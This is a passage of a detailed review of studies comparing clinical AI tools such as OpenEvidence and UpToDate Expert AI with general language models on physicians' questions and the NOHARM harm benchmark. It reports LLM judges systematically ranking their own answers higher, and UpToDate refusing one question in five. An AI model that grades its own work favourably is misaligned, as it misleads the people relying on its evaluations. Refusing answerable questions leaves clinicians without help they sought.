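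The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The team declined, arguing that length and layout are part of what a clinician gets from a product. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out which product clinicians prefer to read, but it makes it harder to tell which gives better medical advice, because the comparison doesn't separate content from layout.

The team also dropped all statistics that compared the two clinical tools as a group with the three general models, and limited its conclusion about specialisation to "particular tasks". At the reviewer's request, it added a table of prices. In February 2026, the individual UpToDate plan that includes Expert AI cost about $699 a year. GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, so a 1,000-token answer would cost about 1.4 cents, before any charges for hidden reasoning or search. The team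 did not test the systems' speed or the quality of their citations, and listed both omissions as limitations.

The editor and a reviewer made the most important request, which was to have clinicians judge the answers without knowing which system had written them. The team built a new test to do this, and after the second round of review it agreed to call that test the study's primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

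### One hundred questions from clinicians

The team built this test, which it named "real clinical queries" (RCQ), from 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's internal GPT system during routine care, with identifying details removed. It put the questions to the five systems and to Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears with Google's search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians. Three randomly assigned physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings. The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and could add notes.

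The last four columns of the table below count, by type of problem, physicians' notes on low-scoring answers (a score of 1 or 2 on any aspect). The team sorted these notes only after a reviewer asked for an error analysis.

| System | Mean rating | Refusals | Factual error | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
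| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Every statistically significant difference in the ratings was between one of the three general models and one of the other three systems. OpenEvidence averaged 0.28 to 0.38 points lower than the general models. If it never scored more than one point below them, it would have scored lower on about one rating in three.

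Clarity accounts for a good part of this gap. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 on clarity, and the team concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". In *what did they actually measure?*, the blogger galsapir (2026) notes that the six systems differed most on clarity and least on clinical correctness. On a scale from 0 (no consistent order among the systems) to 1 (the same order every time), clarity scored 0.29 and correctness 0.14. The blogger considers a terse answer full of citations closer to a feature of a reference tool than a defect.

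Poor clarity only partly explains OpenEvidence's lower rating. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four aspects, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall averages. The notes also list 12 safety-critical omissions for OpenEvidence, against two to four for each general model. Leaving out a warning sign is a medical fault, however clear the answer is, but these counts are only a rough guide because writing notes was optional.

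The tie with Google's AI Overview reflects badly on products that hospitals pay for or physicians rely on. It also shows the drawback of averaging clarity with correctness. The two systems received almost the same rating, although the physicians noted seven factual errors and no disorganised answers from Google, compared with four factual errors and 13 disorganised answers from OpenEvidence. A clinician would probably rather reread a confusing answer than act on a clear but false one.

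#### Did the physicians agree with one another?

The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions from ratings. The team replied that 89–95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, and that the physicians mostly agreed on whether an answer was acceptable (a score of 3 or 4). But most scores were high, so frequent agreement would be expected even by chance. Two physicians who each called nine answers in ten acceptable at random would still agree 82% of the time.

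The averages are more reliable than the individual scores because each physician rated about 25 answers per system, so much of the random disagreement cancels out. All 12 physicians also ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which random noise is unlikely to produce.

A preference that the physicians shared would not cancel out, though. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, told Spichak that this kind of rating favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational. Physicians who used OpenEvidence regularly may also have recognised its answers despite the blinding, because the team kept the answers in their original formats.

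#### Refusals and harm

UpToDate Expert AI refused 19 of the 100 questions, significantly more than any other system except Google's AI Overview, which refused six. The average ratings exclude refusals, and according to galsapir, the significance tests covered only the 74 questions that all six systems answered. If each refusal had counted as a 1, UpToDate's average would have dropped from 3.17 to about 2.76.

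Refusals may not deserve so much weight. When UpToDate's text doesn't cover a question, the physician loses some time to a refusal, but a refusal is safer than a guess. But a physician who gets no answer to one question in five will still want a second tool. The answers UpToDate did give had about as many noted problems as those from GPT and Claude, so its low average may come more from scores of 3 than from seriously bad answers.

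The team detected no difference between the systems in harmful content (P = 0.55) or hallucinations (P = 0.42). The systems may still differ in safety, because there may have been too few harmful or hallucinated answers to compare. The test statistic for harmful content was 4.00, which two harmful answers from different systems to different questions would produce. The statistic for hallucinations was 5.00, which a single hallucinated answer would produce. Some larger counts would give the same values. One hundred questions are also too few to measure rare harm. A system that gives a harmful answer to one question in 50 has a 13% chance of giving none in 100.

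#### Whose questions were they?

All the questions came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT system. A clinician who wanted a guideline may have gone to UpToDate instead, and that question would not be in the sample. The example galsapir quotes from the study is a request for a patient-friendly list of warning signs for back pain. General models are good at writing tasks like this, and few people would open a reference work for one. The selection could unintentionally favour the general models. In a later study that used questions from OpenEvidence's own users, OpenEvidence came first.

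Outsiders can't check how much this matters, because the team published its scoring rubric and sample material but not the full set of questions. galsapir also found no example of an answer that the physicians had marked as wrong. Keeping the questions private stops future models from training on them, but the team could have kept most of that benefit while releasing a third of the questions with all six answers. Other physicians could then have judged the ratings.

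### The dispute after publication

AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and accused its authors of bias. On LinkedIn, the company argued that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary points of style. It also complained that the team had added the clinicians' questions only after reviewers criticised the first version. Kucharski confirms from the review file that the reviewers had raised such concerns and that the third test came later.

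The complaint that the new test was added late is weak, because reviewers are supposed to ask for better evidence. But the team already knew which result would support its paper when it designed the test, which is a reason to want someone independent to repeat it. The complaint about contamination is fair for MedQA and HealthBench but doesn't apply to the private questions. OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination in 2025, and Kucharski wonders whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly.

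More seriously, OpenEvidence questions the authors' motives. It says they had asked for an API to power an in-house medical AI and build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. It sent Nature Medicine's editors a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and journal required, but declined to comment further.

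The request for an API, if it happened, is not suspicious in itself, because the lack of one was among the study's main practical problems. A plan to build a competitor would be a conflict of interest, but the evidence for it is not public. The preprint discloses that Oermann consulted for Google, whose Gemini later received the highest ratings from the physicians, and held equity in three other companies. Blinding limited the influence of such ties on the ratings, but not on the choice of questions or scoring rules.

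UpToDate objected more calmly, saying that the sample was small and couldn't be reproduced by others, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The physicians did rate answers by their own judgment, and random assignment meant that a question about cancer could go to someone who doesn't treat it. Even so, Ghassemi and the physician Adam Rodman, who had no role in the study, considered the clinicians' questions its most compelling part.

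Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati later objected to the study in a Nature Medicine comment, *Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison*. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite the comment for this objection in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*.

Zhao's team also provides some evidence that the choice of benchmark can change the ranking. The team tested ten systems, including OpenEvidence and GPT-5.6-sol but no version of Claude or Gemini, on 1,536 items in Chinese. On multiple-choice questions about guidelines, every system got between 311 and 318 of 319 right. OpenEvidence came seventh on written cases that stated the clinical question, but first on real laboratory reports, where systems had to work out the problem themselves. Zhao and colleagues caution that they used OpenEvidence through its website,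 unlike the other systems, and that a language model graded the open-ended answers.

Prasad (2026) also objects, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, that the study was obsolete when it came out because its latest tests were already four months old. This is largely right for a doctor choosing between today's products, and it applies to the clinical tools as much as to the general models. The 100 questions could remain useful for longer because the NYU team can test each new version on them, though no one else can while the questions stay private.

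## How did OpenEvidence win when the questions came from its own users?

In late June 2026, less than three weeks after the Nature Medicine study appeared, Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues posted a preprint with the opposite result. They asked 149 US physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, two at a time, without knowing which system had written each. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five aspects they judged, including accuracy. However, most of the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company helped run the study.

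### Questions, answers and raters

The team called its question set Real-POCQi, short for real-world point-of-care queries, which are questions physicians ask while looking after patients. It drew them from more than seven million questions that US physicians asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. The team excluded follow-up questions, questions in other languages, questions that might identify a patient, and requests for translations, summaries or paperwork. It sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with information about a patient, and had Claude Opus 4.6 reword them slightly. The final set has 620 questions from 30 specialties. The team also used 187 questions from HealthBench so the result would not depend on OpenEvidence's questions alone.

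Many of the questions ask for facts a physician could look up. A random sample of 20 includes what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a mass, whether oral fluconazole is contraindicated in pregnancy, and whether semaglutide is associated with a particular eye disease. None of the 20 is longer than 30 words, and hardly any describe an individual patient. Oermann, of the NYU team, told Palmer that these questions were far longer than the ones from NYU. That is hard to reconcile with the sample, although 20 questions could easily miss some long ones. The mix of these real questions is also artificial, because each specialty was sampled equally and a small field therefore has as much weight as family medicine.

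All four systems answered through APIs, so the team avoided the website problems that had complicated the NYU comparison. The general models could search the web, but they received each question with little instruction on how to answer a physician. OpenEvidence's system had no version number, so the team identified it only by the date, 15 June.

Each physician received questions from their own specialty, with two answers side by side in identical formatting. Software picked the two systems and their order at random. The physician judged which answer was more accurate, more useful for clinical care, based on more authoritative sources, easier to verify and more complete. Each judgement used a five-point scale, from one answer being much better, through "about equal", to the other being much better. Physicians rated about ten pairs each on average.

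Matching by specialty is better than NYU's random assignment for catching errors, because a cardiologist is more likely to spot a mistake about heart drugs. It is less clearly better for judging usefulness, because clinicians often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their own field, and a specialist may not know what a non-specialist needs to be told.

The differences physicians had to judge could be small. In one comparison shown in the preprint, the question was which laboratory tests to monitor every year after weight-loss surgery. Both answers list a blood count, a metabolic panel, iron, folate, vitamin D and calcium, and both refer to the same surgical society for the schedule. But one gives the schedule as every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and annually after that, and the other as every three to six months in the first year and then annually. A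 physician who didn't know the guideline by heart would have had to look it up to judge which answer was more accurate.

### What the win difference measures

The study reports its results as win differences. The win difference between systems A and B is the share of comparisons in which physicians preferred A, minus the share in which they preferred B:

Δ(A, B) = P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

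On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of pairs, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the other 40.3% as ties. This gives OpenEvidence a win difference of 30.3 points. Excluding ties, it won about three in four comparisons.

The main analysis used only the ratings of the 100 physicians who saw the answers without citations. The team averaged each system's win differences against its three rivals, weighting each rival equally.

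| Aspect | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

To test whether these leads could be due to chance, the team repeatedly flipped the winner of each pair at random and checked how often this produced a lead as large as the real one. For OpenEvidence, this happened less than once in a thousand tries on every aspect.

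Each row adds up to about zero because one system's win is another's loss, so the general models' scores include their losses to OpenEvidence. The physicians rated the general models quite differently from one another. Gemini stayed close to zero on every aspect because it offset its losses to OpenEvidence with wins over the other general models, while GPT-5.5 did worst on all five.

The study had no reference answers to count errors against, so OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on accuracy doesn't measure how many mistakes it made, or how many fewer it made than its rivals. Even if two systems answered every question correctly, one could still win many comparisons by giving slightly more precise figures. Physicians could also declare a tie between two wrong answers.

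When the team counted only ratings of "much better" as wins, OpenEvidence's lead fell to 9.6 points on accuracy but was still 19.9 points on clinical utility. Much of the accuracy lead therefore came from answers that physicians found only somewhat more accurate.

### Answer length, familiarity and HealthBench

The team repeated the analysis in several ways to check whether something other than quality could explain the result. The table shows OpenEvidence's average win difference for each analysis. The rows on length and OpenEvidence accounts combine physicians who saw citations with those who did not, so each of these rows is best compared with its counterpart.

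| Comparisons included | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 35.9 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 43.5 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17.2 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 12.1 | 28.1 |
| Rater had an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Rater had no account | 22.6 | 28.7 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 33.7 |
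| HealthBench questions only | 14.1 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 25.3 |

All four systems did better on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's win difference was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and 2.1 points when it was longer. Its overall score is much closer to the lower figure, which suggests that its answers were usually shorter. GPT-5.5 might have lost less often if it had been told to write more. But OpenEvidence led on all five aspects even when its answer was shorter, so length cannot fully explain its lead.

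The rows on length also don't isolate the effect of length. If GPT-5.5 wrote the shortest answers, it was the rival more often when OpenEvidence's answer was longer. Some of the difference between the two rows may therefore come from GPT-5.5 being a weaker rival.

Physicians with an OpenEvidence account favoured its answers more than those who had never had one. They may have recognised the style, or signed up because they already liked this kind of answer. But OpenEvidence also had a large lead among physicians without an account, so familiarity can't explain most of its lead.

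The HealthBench result is in some ways the most informative, because OpenEvidence did not supply those questions. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points, a little over half its lead on its own users' questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 25.3 points, so the true lead could be very small or as large as in the main analysis. Even so, the result is a sharp reversal from the HealthBench test at NYU, where language models did the grading and the clinical tools trailed badly.

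### Sources that the raters could not see

In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, which the physicians had the least information to judge. They saw no citations, so they could rely only on guidelines or journals named in the text and on their general impression of the answer. The lead is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of the sources themselves.

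The team had good reason to hide the citations, because they could have revealed which system wrote the answer. It randomly assigned other physicians to see the citations and reported their ratings as a secondary analysis. In that group, OpenEvidence's lead rose to 59.3 points on source quality and 59.7 on verifiability. Its lead also rose from 24.7 to 35.7 points on accuracy and from 30.9 to 51.6 on completeness.

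The rise on completeness is surprising, because adding references doesn't change how fully an answer covers a question. Only 49 physicians saw citations, so some of the rise may come from differences between the two groups, but the confidence intervals for completeness don't overlap. More likely, the citations either improved physicians' opinion of the whole answer or helped them recognise OpenEvidence. Either way, the physicians probably didn't judge the five aspects entirely separately, so the five leads are weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

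### OpenEvidence's part in the study

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence proposed the comparison to the researchers three days after the Nature Medicine paper came out, which would have been 15 June. The first emails to physicians went out on 16 June, according to the preprint, so the researchers and the company must have agreed on how to collect the data within about a day, unless OpenEvidence had already prepared much of it.

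OpenEvidence helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. The preprint discloses this, as Spichak notes, and describes substantial safeguards. Feng and two colleagues fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and the team published all the questions, answers, ratings and code. The NYU team, by contrast, had kept most of its questions private.

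The researchers had ties to the company, though. One of them, Anupam Jena of Harvard Medical School, was already analysing 90 million OpenEvidence queries in May, according to Boing Boing. He and Samuel Finlayson, one of the company's contacts for Feng's study, later co-authored the JAMA study of clinicians' questions, which Nonalgorithmic describes. Such collaborations are ordinary, and Jena did not run the statistics. But a team that relies on a company for data has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

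The safeguards also do less to prevent bias in the choice of questions than in the analysis. Like NYU's questions to GPT, these came from people who had already chosen the tool, perhaps because they knew what it was good at. According to the preprint, this may have shaped the mix of questions. If so, OpenEvidence had an advantage that blinding could not remove.

Recruitment is another weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Account holders made up 42% of the physicians invited but 52% of those who completed the evaluation.

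Such a low response rate would make an opinion poll about OpenEvidence unreliable, but it matters less in a blinded comparison, because admirers of the company can't deliberately favour its answers unless they recognise them. However, the few physicians who volunteered may have liked a certain style of answer more than their colleagues would. The separate results for physicians without accounts only partly address this, because those physicians were volunteers too.

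### Can physicians' preferences stand in for accuracy?

Agreement among the physicians was modest, even though the team counted two ratings as agreeing if they were no more than one step apart on the five-step scale. Two people choosing ratings at random would agree by this definition 52% of the time. Few pairs of answers received a second rating, since the 1,156 ratings on Real-POCQi were spread across 620 questions and six possible pairings of systems.

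As in the NYU study, random disagreement largely cancels out in the averages, but a preference shared by most physicians would not. The team recalculated the confidence interval for OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy, assuming that ratings by the same physician tend to be similar, and it hardly changed.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a preference, from 26,804 blinded comparisons by clinicians in more than 28 countries, using other questions and models. The clinicians chose the better of two answers and also scored answers on accuracy and harmlessness. The answers they preferred were systematically longer. In a subset of about 5,200 comparisons with complete data, clinicians scored the answer they preferred no higher on accuracy than the one they rejected in 39.0% of cases. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their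 choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

The paper's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety seems somewhat too strong. The preferred answer was less accurate in only 2.1% of cases, so nearly all of that 39.0% were ties. A clinician who finds two answers equally accurate may sensibly choose the clearer one. Completeness also affects safety, because an answer that leaves out a necessary test can harm a patient.

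Feng's team avoided part of the problem by asking about accuracy directly instead of asking for an overall favourite. But a confident, well-organised answer could probably raise ratings of accuracy, just as a list of references could raise ratings of completeness. The study gives good evidence that physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to these questions, and weaker evidence that the answers contained fewer medical errors.

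### Language models as judges

Feng's team also tested whether LLMs could replace the physicians as judges. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same pairs on the same five aspects, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but often ranked the others differently. They were also overconfident and favoured their own answers, most of all on accuracy. They agreed with the physicians most on completeness, where both groups tended to prefer longer answers.

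OpenEvidence's first place gets some extra support from its competitors' own models, whose judgments mostly matched that result. The support is limited because those judgments shared at least one of the physicians' likely biases, favouring longer answers.

Other researchers have since used Real-POCQi to measure how strongly models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight general-purpose models answer all 620 questions, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them on average, and the mean gap was 1.22 places.

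The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked them at about 4.7. Answer quality can't explain the gap, because all the judges ranked the same text. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places. The models were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which is still there when the names are hidden. Longer answers ranked higher here too, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length.

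These results make it risky to use general models to judge a comparison between themselves and a clinical tool, because each general model would have a judge on the panel that tends to favour it, and the clinical tool would have none. However, Ansari and colleagues did not test OpenEvidence. They also had not finished checking their rankings against physicians' judgments, so it is unclear whether physicians would also rank Claude Opus 5 first.

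Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, removed clinical details from many Real-POCQi questions to test whether four general models would still answer too confidently. Telling the models to list what evidence was present and missing, and to avoid a definite answer if the evidence was insufficient, cut the share of unsafe, overconfident answers on these questions from 47.0% to 15.7%, as graded by GPT-5.4-nano. Across all three benchmarks in the study, the reduction was 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers, but 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. In a sample reviewed by blinded clinicians, GPT-5.4-nano flagged every unsafe answer but also 45% of the safe ones.

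The general models in Feng's comparison were given very little instruction. A hospital could add its own instructions, and Afrasyab's results suggest that this would change the answers considerably, though not always for the better. On cases that did contain enough information, the same instruction lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%.

Both projects reused the questions but not the physicians' ratings. Nobody appears to have published an independent reanalysis of the ratings, although anyone can download them. An obvious one would include only HealthBench questions, answers without citations and physicians without an OpenEvidence account. That would remove several of the company's possible advantages, but it would probably leave only about 80 comparisons involving OpenEvidence. The margin of error would then be at least 16 points, more than the 14.1-point accuracy lead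 being tested.

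## Which systems give advice with less potential for severe harm?

Both earlier comparisons relied heavily on physicians' opinions of finished answers, and most of the questions came from people who had already chosen an AI system. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) avoids both problems by scoring answers on the actions they recommend and by using questions that primary care physicians wrote to human specialists. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), most of them from Stanford, Harvard and their teaching hospitals, describe the benchmark and its results in *First, do NOHARM*. They posted a first version in December 2025 and a thoroughly revised one on 13 July 2026.

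In the July version, four clinical tools made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. Palmer reports that general-purpose models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have been such an error in 37% of cases.

### From consultations to a list of rated actions

NOHARM uses 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. They come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record but without seeing the patient. From 16,399 consultations, the research team kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a reply, then picked out 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists reviewed these candidates, and a single rejection excluded a case. Physicians altered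 details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could recognise the patients.

For each of the 100 cases, a language model proposed 20 changes, such as an extra illness in the patient's history, and specialists chose ten that should not affect the advice. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether irrelevant changes alter a system's recommendations.

To list the actions a physician might take in each case, the team asked eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for both good and bad recommendations. The models produced 17,278. A physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

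| Rating | Experts' judgment | Error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend | Omission | Severe |
| 8 | Recommend | Omission | Moderate |
| 7 | Recommend | Omission | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3 | Do not recommend | Commission | Mild |
| 2 | Do not recommend | Commission | Moderate |
| 1 | Do not recommend | Commission | Severe |

For an uncomplicated urinary infection, for instance, leaving out a first-line antibiotic is an error of omission, and suggesting opioids for the pain is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe, and otherwise drops to the next tier. The raters agreed well, with all three ratings within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

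All eight models used to help write the list were general-purpose models. A clinical tool therefore gets no credit for recommending a useful test that is missing from the list because none of them suggested it. This probably favours the general models slightly. A dangerous recommendation that only one system makes can also go unpenalised, so NOHARM is better at finding omissions than at finding unusual bad advice.

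### An automated grader

Physicians could not have read tens of thousands of answers, so the team automated the grading. Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, splits each answer into separate actions and matches them to the list. Gemini 3.5 Flash then reviews the matches and corrects mistakes.

Three physicians labelled 1,410 actions by hand to check the grader. Its agreement with them was 0.804 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians' agreement with one another was slightly lower, at 0.784. Replacing the reviewing model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 0.816, so the result depends little on using a Google model for that step.

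LLM judges do much worse when they have to decide how good an answer is. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on automated harm grading, cites an experiment in which language models' absolute scores agreed barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042). NOHARM's grader has the easier task of checking whether an answer recommends, for example, a colonoscopy, whose value is already on the list. This task also gives a model less room to favour its own style than the rankings of whole answers on Real-POCQi do.

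### Scoring an invented case

The main score, the severity-weighted F1, combines precision (*P*), which falls when a system recommends things it shouldn't, and recall (*R*), which falls when it leaves out things it should recommend.

*P* = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all listed actions recommended

*R* = weight of the appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions on the list

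F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Actions in the mild tier have a weight of 1, those in the moderate tier 8 and those in the severe tier 24. Uncertain actions have a weight of one third, and a partly covered action earns half credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a physician asks about a tired 68-year-old man whose blood tests show anaemia from a lack of iron. At his age the cause could be a bleeding bowel cancer. The list has six actions, and an AI system recommends four of them.

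| Possible action | Rating | Weight | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer for endoscopy of the stomach and bowel | 9 | 24 | Yes |
| Start iron tablets | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Test for coeliac disease | 8 | 8 | No |
| Repeat the blood count in four weeks | 7 | 1 | No |
| Measure vitamin B12 | 5 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Order a CT scan of the abdomen | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The appropriate actions that the system recommended have a total weight of 24 + 8 = 32. All its recommendations have a total weight of 33⅓, so its precision is 32 ÷ 33⅓ = 0.96. All the appropriate actions on the list have a total weight of 41, so its recall is 32 ÷ 41 = 0.78. The F1 score is 0.86.

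If the system had left out the endoscopy, the same formula would give 0.32. But the team sets the score to zero for any answer with a severe error. It also lowers recall for answers longer than 1,573 characters, roughly 250 words, because a system could otherwise raise its score by listing as many suggestions as possible.

No study of patients shows that missing an endoscopy is exactly three times as bad as missing the iron tablets. The team chose the weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of systems. Removing both the severe-error rule and the length penalty also made little difference to the ranking (correlation 0.99). A score of 86% has no clinical meaning by itself, though. For most readers, the share of cases with a severe error is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the weights.

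### The results of July 2026

The main analysis compared four clinical tools (AMBOSS's LiSA, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and OpenEvidence) with 20 language models. The team tested the systems through APIs in May and June 2026. LiSA had the lowest rate of severe errors, at 2.9%, and an F1 score of 86.15%, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026).

An answer that recommends nothing can't make an error of commission, so the 37% for doing nothing must be the share of cases with at least one action that all the experts considered critical. Even if every severe error had been an omission, the best general model would have missed a critical action in about a quarter of those cases (8.9 / 37), and the clinical tools in 8% to 15% of them. More than 80% of the severe errors were in fact omissions, so these systems fairly often failed to mention something essential but rarely recommended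 something very dangerous.

The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant, although both AMBOSS and Doximity advertised their places in the ranking. The number of tests makes this surprising at first, since 2.9% and 5.4% of 1,100 are about 32 and 59 cases. But a system that misses the endoscopy in one version of the anaemia case will probably miss it in several others. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case. The usual formula for the effective sample size, with 11 versions per case, is

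1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation)

which gives between 116 and 183. The benchmark therefore holds about as much information as 150 unrelated cases, of which LiSA would have failed about four and the worst clinical tool about eight.

By the same calculation, the best general model would have failed about 13, which is not far from eight. A test that compares two systems case by case can detect smaller differences than these counts suggest. Still, the evidence that the clinical tools do better as a group is stronger than the evidence that any one of them beats the best general model. The worst general model, with a rate of 24.6%, matters less because nobody choosing a tool has to consider it.

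The group comparison was between all four clinical tools and four general models: the best from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The clinical group did better. The general models had an advantage because they were picked by their scores, while the clinical group included its worst member. But the open-weight model may have lowered the general group's average, and a hospital that can buy any model has little reason to care about that one.

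Every system did worse on the variants than on the original cases, but the clinical tools' performance fell less. This doesn't fit well with the earlier experiments on distraction, but those experiments used a much cruder search than the companies presumably use.

### Can prompts, reviewers or newer models close the gap?

When the prompt given with each case encouraged complete recommendations, the general models scored better and the clinical tools scored worse. As a group, the clinical tools still scored better than the general models under every prompt.

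The general models' gain makes sense because leaving things out was their main weakness, but the clinical tools' loss is harder to explain. Their makers have probably already told them to be thorough, so a second set of instructions may have interfered with the first, and may also have disrupted the search. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the submission page run by ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, specifies that the instructions and the case arrive as one block of text. A tool that uses the whole block as its search query would search for articles about completeness as well as anaemia.

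Part of the clinical tools' lead over an uninstructed GPT or Claude seems to come from prompt instructions that a hospital could write itself in an afternoon. Some of the lead remained when the general-purpose models were given a better prompt, so the rest must come from something else, such as the clinical tools' sources or the way they process a case.

A second round of checking might reduce the potential for severe harm. The NOHARM study tested three ways for general models to review answers. A model could revise its own answer, a different model could revise it, or several models could answer separately while another combined their answers. The reviewing model always saw the case and everything earlier models had written.

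The best of these teams did better than their members alone, but a poor choice of models, or of their order, made the advice worse than that of a single good model. All the top configurations ended with GPT-5.5, one of the strongest general models in the study, which suggests that the last model needs to be good enough to keep the sound suggestions and reject the rest. A weak model at the end can delete a correct recommendation from a stronger one.

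Clinical products such as UpToDate Expert AI, which uses many agents, may also check their drafts internally. If some of the four tested tools do this, they had an advantage in the comparison that general models can also gain by using more computing and taking longer to answer.

The clinical tools' lead is also a lead over the general models of early summer 2026, which have since been replaced. In July, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In October, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) compared Doximity Ask with the same two models, both of which OpenAI and Anthropic have now replaced. ARISE keeps a public leaderboard, and a full run of a large model costs roughly $125 to $400, so money is hardly an obstacle to testing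 the new ones.

The newer models may not do much better. NOHARM scores have risen only modestly from one generation of models to the next, while MedQA scores have climbed close to the maximum. Among the better half of the models, general ability was almost unrelated to how often a model made severe errors. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a separate medical safety benchmark, also suggests that newer models have improved little. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 73.5 points, but the next four models, including GPT-6 Astra, are too close to separate statistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the NYU team had already tested in February, is fifth with 68.5 points. All five are general models, so the benchmark can't show whether clinical tools are still ahead.

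### The near-tie of December 2025

The results from the first version of NOHARM, seven months earlier, were much less clear. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists the leading overall scores from that version.

| System | Type | Overall score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 | Clinical | 62.3% |
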